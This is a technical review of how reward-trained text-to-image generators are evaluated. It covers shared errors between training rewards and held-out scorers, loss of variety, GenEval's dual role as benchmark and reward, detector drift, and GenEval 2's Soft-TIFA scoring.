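Counting how often one image scores higher than another gives a result that doesn't depend on a scorer's units. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, trained small networks to predict an image's HPSv2 score from the prompt and the starting noise alone. For each of 100 prompts, they used a network to select the most promising of 100 noises and generated one image from it with Stable Diffusion XL. They counted how often that image scored higher than one from an unselected noise.

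| Scorer | Wins per 100 prompts, three networks |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 (target) | 52, 55, 58 |
| HPSv3 | 54, 57, 61 |
| PickScore | 50, 53, 56 |
| ImageReward | 39, 41, 43 |
| All four at once | 12, 14, 16 |

The apparent failure to transfer in the last row follows mostly from how small the effect was. If selection did nothing and the four scorers were unrelated, an image would win on all four about 6 times in 100. With the best network's separate win rates, unrelated scorers would all agree on a win about 8 or 9 times, and they agreed on 16. On 100 prompts, chance alone moves a count by about five, so even the target's 58 wins are weak evidence of an improvement, and transfer is hard to judge without a clear improvement on the target.

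Counting wins also hides the size of each difference, since one in the third decimal counts as much as an obvious one, so it helps to report the average change as well. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion XL, a network of the same type as the best one above, retrained to predict PickScore, raised the average ImageReward from 0.58 to 0.64, so the unselected image does not always get the higher ImageReward score.

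Kim and Mills conclude that HPSv2 and PickScore make better targets for this kind of selection than ImageReward. Their counts do not test that, because their networks learned to predict HPSv2 or PickScore, never ImageReward. The counts show how well gains from targeting those two scorers carry over to ImageReward. Ma and colleagues did use ImageReward as a target, and among their three single verifiers it produced the highest Gemini grade and the only row without a loss.

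## When held-out scorers share the errors of the training reward

When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the pictures converged on a single style while every held-out score rose. They suspected that the held-out scorers resemble PickScore too closely. Keeping a scorer out of training only ensures that the generator has not adapted to it directly. The scorer may still overrate the same images as the training reward, and then its score rises whether or not the images improve.

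Scorers can resemble each other because they start from the same network. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) notes that CLIPScore, the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all rely on CLIP. PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same large version, ViT-H/14, according to the descriptions in *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) and *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026). Scorers can also learn from the same images, prompts or annotators, or from different annotators with similar taste. *Arena-T2I Hard* reports that PickScore's scores depend much more on aesthetic appeal than on the finer points of the prompt, partly because its annotators gave only an overall verdict. Other scorers trained on overall verdicts may also favor aesthetic appeal.

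Many papers treat a scorer as an independent check if it was not used in training. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) trains on PickScore and CLIPScore, then reports HPSv2.1, ImageReward and UnifiedReward as "out-of-domain" scorers, although HPSv2.1 is a fine-tuned CLIP model, like PickScore. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) prefers PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward to CLIPScore and aesthetic predictors because the first three learned from human comparisons. That is a good reason to expect those three to be more accurate, but it does not make their errors independent.

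### A small model of shared errors

Suppose that the training reward $r$ is the sum of an image's true quality $q$, an error $s$ that other scorers share, and an error $e$ of its own. A held-out scorer $h$ has the same shared error and a different error of its own:

$$r=q+s+e,\qquad h=q+s+e'$$

Let all four parts be independent, with a bell-curve distribution, an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Now choose an image whose reward is 3 units above average. Nothing distinguishes the three parts of $r$ statistically, so on average each supplies a third of the total:

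$$\mathbb E[q\mid r=3]=\mathbb E[s\mid r=3]=\mathbb E[e\mid r=3]=1$$

The image is 1 unit better than average, but the held-out scorer $h$ shows a gain of 2 because its score includes the error it shares with the training reward. A scorer with independent errors would show a gain of 1. A researcher who looked only at $h$ would conclude that two-thirds of the training reward's gain of 3 had carried over, when only a third of it reflected better quality.

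Adding more scorers of the same type doesn't remove the shared error. The average of ten scorers that all contain $s$ still shows a gain of 2, because averaging reduces only their separate errors. Agreement between scorers doesn't rule out shared error either. Here $r$ and $h$ have a correlation of 2/3, the same as if there were no shared error and quality had a variance of 2. Distinguishing the two cases requires human judgments or a scorer known to make different mistakes.

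With unequal variances, the two shares become

$$\frac{\text{real gain}}{\text{reward gain}}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad \frac{\text{held-out gain}}{\text{reward gain}}=\frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Late in training, when few real improvements remain, $\sigma_q^2$ is small. If it reaches zero and the two errors keep equal variances, another 3 units of reward add 1.5 units to the held-out score and nothing to quality. Even this understates the possible harm, because errors in the model are unrelated to quality, so quality never falls. In practice it can fall. Huge lettering, for example, raises a text-recognition score by crowding out the rest of the picture.

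### Pick-a-Pic on both sides

Preference data can link a generator to its scorer. For example, Diffusion-DPO usually trains generators on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, which PickScore was also trained on, so PickScore is a less independent test of those generators than it appears.

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared several trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original. The table gives the percentage of Pick-a-Pic test prompts on which each scorer rated the trained version's image higher.

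| Training on Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, public version | 77.8 | 69.3 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 56.9 |
| Preferred images only | 80.0 | 84.2 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 59.3 |

For Diffusion-DPO, PickScore gave the most favourable result, 8.5 points above HPSv2's. The gap was similar on prompts from HPSv2's dataset but under three points on PartiPrompts, a more general collection. Diffusion-DPO and PickScore both fit the Bradley–Terry formula to Pick-a-Pic users' choices, so they probably learned some of the same quirks.

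The second row fits that explanation less well. Ordinary training on the preferred images used the same collection, yet its win rates were higher under HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor than under PickScore. Shared data therefore does not always give the related scorer the highest win rate. Perhaps the overlap matters more when training also uses the rejected images, as DPO does. Win rates are only loosely comparable between columns, because a noisier scorer produces win rates closer to 50%.

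With the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the gain depended even more on the scorer. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), Diffusion-DPO raised the average PickScore on Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.2203 to 0.2256 and ImageReward from 0.51 to 0.76, while the aesthetic score stayed at 5.99. The rise in PickScore is best read as the result of a test on new prompts. The rise in ImageReward is better evidence of transfer because ImageReward has a different network and different annotators.

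### A bias against detail

Scorers built on CLIP, or on the similar network BLIP, may also share a bias against detailed images. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, explain it with information theory. They divide the information in an image $v$ into the part it shares with the text $t$ and everything else, such as texture and atmosphere:

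$$I(v)=I(v;t)+I(v\mid t),\qquad \text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain image with 16 units, 8 of them shared with the prompt, scores $8/\sqrt{160}=0.63$. A detailed image with 36 units, 9 of them shared, scores $9/\sqrt{360}=0.47$. The detailed image covers more of the prompt but scores lower because its extra detail increases the denominator. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP computes a cosine between two learned vectors and does not measure information. Ba and colleagues do not derive the approximation.

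To test the idea, they had a language model expand simple prompts, then generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

| Scorer | Simple prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP's matching score | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.03 | 22.01 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.56 | 6.78 |

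The drop is clear for CLIP and BLIP themselves, modest for ImageReward, and negligible for HPSv2 and PickScore. Some of it may be justified, because an expanded prompt can add things the user never requested. Ba and colleagues also report how often each scorer rates images from expanded prompts above ordinary ones, but they assume the expanded-prompt images are better. PickScore rated those images higher in 75.4% of pairs, close to its 74.8% agreement with ordinary human preferences, so this test shows no special bias in PickScore. Their own scorer did so in every pair, perhaps because it had learned to recognise images from newer generators.

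Their training runs are more informative. They fine-tuned the Turbo model with DRaFT, once on PickScore and once on HP, their own scorer, which takes only the image as input. Neither run used any of the scorers below.

| Scorer | Base model | Trained on PickScore | Trained on HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 1.106 | 1.069 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.278 |
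| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.56 | 6.92 | 6.67 |

Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the HP-trained version to the PickScore-trained one 62% of the time. The team noticed distorted colours and style in the PickScore-trained images, and the images' score on GenEval's colour task fell from 0.80 to 0.74. ImageReward and the aesthetic score still favoured these images, so someone who had checked only those two scores would have chosen the generator the annotators liked less.

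The HP-trained version is also evidence that CLIPScore and ImageReward are not generally biased against detail. A measure of detail based on JPEG compression rose from 313 to 335, but both scores rose too, and people preferred the images to the base model's 71% of the time. Detail apparently lowers these scores only in some cases. A fall in CLIPScore after training may therefore reflect a worse match to the prompt or just a busier picture, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

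### Two judges with opposite errors

Shared errors matter even more when a scorer compares two methods but shares errors with only one method's training reward. In the small model, suppose one method gains 3 units on a reward that contains error $s_1$, and another gains 3 units on a different reward that contains error $s_2$. Both improve quality by 1 unit. A held-out scorer that contains $s_1$ shows a gain of 2 for the first method and 1 for the second, and a scorer that contains $s_2$ shows the reverse.

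Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, found this pattern when comparing reward training with best-of-16. The trained generator was the public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose reward was GenEval, and it made one image per prompt. For best-of-16, the base model made 16 images per prompt, and InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model, picked the one most likely to show what the prompt described.

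The 398 prompts were new. Of these, 258 asked for harder combinations of objects that GenEval's detector knows, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The other 140 used objects it does not know. Two automatic judges checked the images:

- The detector judge applied GenEval's rules to the output of OWLv2, a detector that took no part in training, but it kept GenEval's CLIP-based colour classifier.
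- The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each part of the prompt.

Bhatnagar fixed the guidance strength, the picker, the budget of 16 images and one main test before generating any test images. In the main test, an image counted as correct only if both judges passed it. Best-of-16 was correct on 58.8% of prompts and the trained generator on 68.0%, a gap of 9.3 points before rounding (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Best-of-16 trailed by 9.6 points when scored by the detector judge alone, but led by 2.0 points when scored by the VLM judge alone, a lead that could be chance.

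People then labelled one image from each method for every prompt, without knowing which method had made it. A second check repeated this with a new random draw of images. The table gives best-of-16's accuracy minus the trained generator's, in percentage points.

| Judged by | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5 | −6.5 |
| Both automatic judges | −10.1 | −10.1 |
| Detector judge | −10.8 | −10.3 |
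| VLM judge | +0.5 | +3.5 |

The labels from the first check show where the errors came from.

| Judge | Correct images passed: best-of-16 / trained | Wrong images passed: best-of-16 / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| VLM | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

People found 70.4% of the base model's best-of-16 images correct and 75.9% of the trained generator's, a gap of 5.5 points. The detector judge passed 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 images and 13.6% of the wrong ones, so its overall pass rate was $0.704\times0.789+0.296\times0.136=59.6\%$. The same calculation for the trained generator gives 70.3%, and the difference matches the judge's 10.8-point gap apart from rounding. This gap is roughly double the one people found because the detector judge rejected a larger share of the base model's correct images. The VLM judge passed correct images from both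 at equal rates, but it passed almost twice as large a share of the wrong best-of-16 images as of the trained generator's wrong images, which hid the gap.

Most of the detector judge's unevenness came from its colour check, which uses the same classifier as the reward, but the shared classifier explains at most part of it. On prompts with colours, the judge passed the trained generator's correct images about 23 percentage points more often than the base model's. Replacing the classifier with SigLIP, a separately trained network, reduced the difference to 21 points in the first check and 13 in the second. Bhatnagar suggests, without testing it, that training taught the generator to draw colours that this kind of check easily recognises. A scorer can therefore share an error with the reward because it works the same way, even with different weights.

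The VLM judge errs for a similar reason. The picker chose each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the wrong images it chose tend to have faults that vision-language models miss. The picker and the judge both contain a version of the Qwen3 language model, but that cannot be the whole reason, because Idefics3-8B, from a different family, passed 32% of the wrong best-of-16 images and 18% of the wrong images from the trained generator. A Qwen judge four times as large did little better. A judge that is accurate on ordinary images can be much less accurate on images that a similar model has selected.

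The overall gap also combines two very different kinds of prompt. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, best-of-16 was behind by 37 and 39 points in the two human checks. On the other 319, it was about two points ahead. In a third check, a person looked through the base model's images in order. The first eight images included a correct one for 52% of the position prompts, while a single trained image was correct for 92%. On prompts without a position, three base images matched one trained image. The overall gap therefore depends on how many of a test's prompts ask for a position.

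The study has several limits. The fixed plan was a time-stamped file in a private repository, and it did not include the human checks. Bhatnagar decided on the first check after seeing the judges disagree, and its gap is not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The second check had its own plan and gives stronger evidence ($p=0.006$), but it used the same prompts and drew from the same stored images. Two people made nearly all the labels in both checks, and most images have only one label. The detector judge's overstatement was not significant in the second check, but it is when the two checks are averaged. Its prompts follow GenEval's wording, which may favour the trained generator. FLUX.1 showed a similar gap of 8.1 points with both judges and no gap with the VLM judge alone, but nobody has labelled those images.

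### What no per-image score can show

The two methods in Bhatnagar's study scored about the same on the usual quality scorers. PickScore averaged 23.31 for the trained generator and 23.32 for best-of-16, and both had aesthetic scores of about 5.4. But the trained generator's images for a given prompt were more alike. Averaging per-image scores can't detect this, even when the scores come from people rating single images. Fifty different pictures that average 0.28 get the same result as fifty copies of one picture that scores 0.28.

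Reward training pushes a generator towards repetition even when the scorer is perfect. Suppose a generator makes one image with a reward of 5 in 60% of cases and another with a reward of 4 in the rest, for an average of 4.6. Making only the first image raises the average to 5. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that, without any restraint, the generator with the highest average reward produces only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, or some mixture of images if several tie. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, but by "reward hacking" they mean this loss of variety, which doesn't require an error in the scorer. Real training usually stops before the optimum, and a KL penalty changes the optimum so that other images keep some probability.

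Measuring variety requires several images for the same prompt. A common method converts each image into a vector $f_i$ and averages the squared distances between all pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\|f_i-f_j\|^2$$

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) compares the vectors of all 780 pairs among 40 images for each of 40 prompts. The vectors come from CLIP or DreamSim, a network fine-tuned on human judgments of similarity. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) also compares colour histograms, so a new background colour can count as variety even when the subject and pose stay the same.

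The Vendi score estimates the number of clearly different images in a set. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair, divides it by the number of images, and computes its eigenvalues $p_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Four identical images have one nonzero eigenvalue, 1, and a score of 1. Two pairs of identical images, with no similarity between the pairs, have two nonzero eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. Three identical images and one unrelated image have nonzero eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75.

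By this measure, 32 images from Bhatnagar's base model counted as 4.28 different images, and 32 from the trained generator counted as 3.08. Some of this drop may come from losing incorrect images, but variety also fell among correct ones. On prompts where both generators had at least eight correct images, eight correct images counted as 2.61 different images for the base model and 2.19 for the trained generator. Sampling settings also affect the count, as the base model scored 4.86 at the weaker guidance strength from which training had started.

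Other measures compare the trained generator's images with the base model's. Jena and colleagues made 50 images for each of 40 prompts and used four:

- **Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** summarises each set of image vectors by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then computes $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$.
- **Recall** draws a sphere around each of the trained generator's images, reaching to its tenth-nearest neighbour. It is the share of the base model's images that fall inside at least one sphere.
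- **Spectral distance**, which they introduced, compares only the spread of the two sets. It adds up the squared differences between the eigenvalues of their covariances, $\sum_i(\lambda_{1,i}-\lambda_{2,i})^2$.
- **Logarithmic spectral distance** does the same with the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so it measures relative changes in spread.

Both a change of style and a loss of variety can raise FID, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. Suppose the base model's images have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. Generator A keeps those variances but moves the average by 3 units, perhaps by turning every photograph into a painting. Generator B keeps the average but reduces the variances to 1 and 0.25. FID is 9 for A and 1.25 for B, so B looks closer to the base model despite losing most of its variety. The spectral distance is 0 for A and about 9.6 for B. But because it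 squares the differences in variance, it gives the same result for a gain as for an equal loss.

Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL with DRaFT on PickScore or HPSv2, then plotted the reward against these measures for different amounts of regularization. A stronger KL penalty preserved more variety but lowered the reward. A strength of 10 worked well for XL, but version 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1.

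Their alternative, annealed importance guidance, mixes the predictions of the two generators during sampling:

$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_{\text{trained}}(x_t,t)$$

The weight $\gamma$ starts at 1 and falls to 0, so the base model sets the rough composition and the trained generator finishes the picture. This kept more variety at a given reward than a KL penalty or scaling down the change in weights, though the advantage was smaller with HPSv2 as the reward. In a study, 36 people saw nine images from each method side by side, so they could judge variety directly. They preferred the mixed version to plain DRaFT for both variety and quality.

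The method assumes that each kind of image the base model makes has a high-scoring version nearby. Jena and colleagues consider this reasonable for style but less so for counts and positions. Bhatnagar found evidence for this difference on 33 prompts where reward training had helped a lot. Using the trained generator for the first 8 of 40 sampling steps and the base model for the rest kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept only 30%. Using the base model for the early steps may therefore restore variety after training for looks, but lose much of the benefit of training for correct layouts.

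## When a benchmark is also the reward: GenEval

Ghosh and colleagues designed GenEval as a test, but it is also a common reward for training generators to produce correct layouts. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3, Janus and Qwen-Image all reported GenEval scores as a main result. In 2025, Liu and colleagues made GenEval one of three training tasks for Flow-GRPO, along with drawing legible text and raising PickScore. *STAR* (2026), a refinement of Flow-GRPO, used the same three tasks and KL penalty strengths. A GenEval score of 0.95 means something different if the generator was trained on GenEval.

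### What training and test have in common

For Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues made their training prompts with GenEval's official scripts, which fill templates with random combinations of words. The training and test prompts therefore share phrasing, objects, colours, positions and counts, and the same detector and colour check grade the images in both training and testing. The two sets differ only in their exact prompts, because the team removed every test prompt from the training set, counting "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as the same prompt.

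This keeps the generator from memorising test prompts but leaves very similar prompts in the training set. With 80 objects and three counts, only 240 counting prompts are possible, so a generator tested on three bears may have trained on two bears and four bears. The rule as described would also keep "a bear right of a bench" in training when the test has "a bench left of a bear", which describes the same scene.

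The team gave the most training prompts to the tasks where the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, was weakest.

| Task | Share of training prompts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Two objects in different colours | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| One object in a given colour | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two objects | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
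| One object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

GenEval's pass-or-fail verdict is a poor training signal for hard prompts. Flow-GRPO compares 24 images per prompt, and if one image in a hundred passes, a group has no passes 79% of the time. All its images then get the same score, and the generator learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues therefore give partial credit. For counting, the reward is

$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

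where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects requested and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number detected. Three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For position and colour, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the position or colour is also right. The final test still uses GenEval's own pass-or-fail rules.

A score of 0.95 therefore means that the generator can combine familiar parts in new ways that this detector accepts. The detector's judgment doesn't always match what a user wants. For example, it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two bounding boxes overlap too much, so the reward favours placing the suitcase well below the table. The score also doesn't measure picture quality, as the drop in DrawBench scores without a KL penalty showed.

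### Three tests farther from training

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the gain extends beyond GenEval's own prompts. In the test closest to training, they trained on 60 of the object classes and tested on 20 others. The overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90, position from 0.26 to 0.84, and counting from 0.53 to 0.86. The generator had clearly learned more than where particular objects go. But the 20 classes were new only to the reward training. The base model could already draw them (0.96 on single objects), and GenEval's detector had been trained on all of them in COCO. If the generator had learned to draw in a way that suits the detector, such as placing objects far apart with clear outlines, that would raise its scores on these classes too.

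Counts not seen in training are a harder test. After the generator trained on two, three and four objects, its score on five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Some of its learning carried over to the new counts, though it still failed about half the time. Some of those failures may be the detector's errors, because an image fails if the detector misses a single object. If the detector found each object 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 86% of correct images with three objects but only 74% of those with six.

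The most distant test is T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, with objects and relationships very different from those in the training prompts.

| Category | Base model | Trained on GenEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D position | 0.285 | 0.545 | +0.260 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 | +0.083 |
| 3D position | 0.374 | 0.447 | +0.073 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | +0.046 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | +0.039 |
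| Non-spatial relationships | 0.315 | 0.320 | +0.005 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | −0.010 |

The largest gains are in position and number, which made up most of the training. Texture and non-spatial relationships, such as one person looking at another, are not trained by GenEval and hardly changed. Of the three tests, this one gives the best evidence that the generator learned the skills themselves. It is still not independent of the reward, because T2I-CompBench also relies on specialised models such as object detectors, which may favour the same easily recognised objects. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread across seeds, so the small drop in texture could be chance. They also did not have people check the images in any of the three tests.

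### How GenEval drifted away from people

GenEval's detector has a further problem, which affects generators that were never trained on it. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each image that eight generators produced for all 553 GenEval prompts. The table compares GenEval's score with the percentage of images that people accepted.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Difference |
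|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | +3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | +5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | +7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | +10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | +8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | +17.7 |

The team calls this benchmark drift, meaning that the detector stayed the same while the images changed. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, where a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. It recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one generated by Bagel, a 2025 model, as a bench. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector reported a bird, probably because objects in the sky in its training photographs were usually birds.

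The errors are large enough to change the ranking. GenEval ranks Gemini below Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people rank it first. Many recent generators have a language model expand the prompt before generating an image. With expanded prompts, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, which leaves little room for GenEval to measure further improvement.

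Drift also affects comparisons between trained and untrained generators. Liu and colleagues report that their generator outperforms GPT-4o on GenEval, 0.95 to 0.84. This 11-point lead is smaller than the error for Gemini, and only their generator was trained to satisfy the detector. A drifting detector could do more damage as a reward, because each correct picture it rejects pushes the generator back towards images that look like COCO.

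A 2026 audit suggests that many of GenEval's rejections may be wrong. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) presents a method that turns a prompt into a list of checks, then edits or redraws the image until it passes or the budget runs out. GenEval failed 227 of the method's images, about one in ten. When the team showed these images to GPT-5.5, it accepted 190.

| Task | Failed by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
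|---|---|---|
| Two objects in different colours | 90 | 75 |
| One object in a given colour | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| One object | 3 | 3 |

GenEval failed one picture of a blue carrot because it detected no carrot, and another image because it counted three microwaves where GPT-5.5 accepted four. The 84% acceptance rate applies only to images that GenEval had failed, and Mun and colleagues point out that it is not the share of all correct images that GenEval rejects. They did not audit the images that passed, and no person checked GPT-5.5's verdicts, which may have been too lenient. Most of the images GenEval failed had probably passed the method's own automatic checks, so any remaining faults were likely ones that automatic judges tend to miss.

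### A harder test with a newer judge

Kamath and colleagues propose a replacement, GenEval 2, which has 800 prompts built from templates. Each prompt contains three to ten atoms, where an atom is a single object, attribute, count or relation. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms. Half of the 40 objects come from outside COCO, counts go up to seven, and the prompts include materials, patterns and actions such as chasing.

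The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, one question per atom and records the probability $p_i$ that it gives to the correct answer. It combines the $N$ probabilities in two ways:

$$\text{AM}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i,\qquad \text{GM}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that an image gets right, and the geometric mean (GM) is meant to reflect whether it gets the whole prompt right. For one FLUX.1 image of the bicycles and cows, the model gave 0.99 to five atoms and almost zero to both counts, so the AM is 0.71 and the GM is only 0.01.

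The GM is not a percentage of correct images, though. Suppose one atom gets 0.01 and the rest get 0.99. The GM is then 0.21 for a prompt with three atoms and 0.63 for one with ten, but a person would reject both images. This is probably one reason Gemini 2.5 Flash Image has an average GM of 44.6 out of 100 even though people accepted only 31.0% of its images.

The GM is still good at separating correct images from incorrect ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect image, the correct one has the higher GM 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore using the same model. Soft-TIFA is weak on verbs. People accepted 65% of the actions drawn by four recent generators, while Soft-TIFA gave those actions an average score of 31.

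Kamath and colleagues repeated the scoring with three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore became less accurate on generators newer than the Qwen version it used. Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy, perhaps because simple questions are less sensitive to changes in image style, but the team warns that it could also drift over a longer period.

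In 2026, researchers began training on GenEval 2 as well. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) used GenEval 2's scoring method and the same Qwen3-VL-8B judge as the reward, with separate prompts. It rewards each atom separately and directs the reward to the relevant part of the image. This raised the average score of FLUX.2-dev from 83.2 to 86.0, while Flow-GRPO with the same judge reached 84.5. On Qwen-Image-Bench, an outside test of overall quality, *CAST* raised the score from 52.8 to 53.4, a gain of only about 1.5 noise units, and Flow-GRPO scored 52.7.

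PickScore would be a poor outside check for this kind of training. Yu and Lu compared it with GenEval 2 on pairs of images for the same prompt, using 307,772 images from four generators. The two scorers gave the same image the higher score in only 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs, depending on the generator, which is barely better than chance.

A judge is more informative when it comes from a different model family than the model used in training. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model find the error in each image and trained the generator to correct only that error. After training on prompts separate from the benchmark's, Qwen-Image-2512 rose from 31.8 to 49.0 GM on GenEval 2. The model that found the errors was a larger relative of GenEval 2's judge, so the team also used a judge from a different family, InternVL3.5. With that judge,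 the generator's score rose from 48.8 to 62.8, so most of the gain does not depend on using a Qwen judge.

The same study found that gains can carry over between GenEval and GenEval 2 without extending to other kinds of prompts. One comparison method learned from short edits to the user's prompt. After training on GenEval 2 prompts, it raised Qwen-Image-2512's score on the original GenEval from 73.9 to 77.9, slightly more than the team's method did. On OneIG-Bench, which has longer scene descriptions, it raised the score only from 82.9 to 83.0, while the team's method reached 84.1. GenEval and GenEval 2 use different judges but similar short, templated prompts, so gains on both are weak evidence of improvement on the prompts users actually write.

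The next table compares these results with others on GenEval 2. The first two rows come from Kamath and colleagues, and the FLUX.2 rows come from Mun and colleagues. The figure for FLUX.2-dev is an average of its scores at each prompt length. Small differences between studies mean little because their settings may differ.

| Generator | GM | AM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.6 | 82.8 |
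| Qwen-Image | 33.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 31.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, trained to correct errors | 49.0 | 84.2 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 42.1 | – |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 34.2 | 79.1 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B with EPIC | 71.5 | 90.3 |

The highest score comes from EPIC, which uses search rather than training. It ran the generator or an editor an average of 13.6 times per prompt and used a model related to the judge to help plan and check the images. On DrawBench, people did not significantly prefer its images overall to those FLUX.2-Klein made in a single attempt.

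### Rewards without a learned judge

A more radical way to avoid a detector's errors is to train on pictures that an ordinary program can check. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one above) uses coloured circles, squares and triangles on plain backgrounds. Its task generator builds a scene, lists facts that are true of it, and turns some of them into a prompt, so every prompt can be satisfied.

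The checking program separates the image by colour, finds connected regions and classifies each one from measurements of its outline. It then tests every requirement and gives partial credit. For "left of", the credit is

$$q=\min\big(1,\;\max(0,\;\delta/m)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is how far the first group's centre lies to the left of the second's and $m$ is the required margin. If the margin is 40 pixels and the distance is 10, the credit is 0.25. The reward is a weighted sum of these credits, reduced by a penalty that stops the generator from gaining much by satisfying one easy requirement and ignoring the others.

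Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on 100,000 simple tasks of this kind. They also trained a version on GenEval 2 for comparison.

| Scorer | Before training | Trained on shapes | Trained on GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape tasks | 0.028 | 0.283 | 0.039 |
| GenEval | 0.616 | 0.729 | 0.688 |
| GenEval 2 | 0.237 | 0.268 | 0.454 |
| Text accuracy | 0.476 | 0.587 | 0.501 |
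| ImageReward | 0.929 | 1.114 | 1.110 |
| HPSv3 | 7.689 | 8.275 | 8.289 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.297 |
| Aesthetic | 5.517 | 5.483 | 5.523 |

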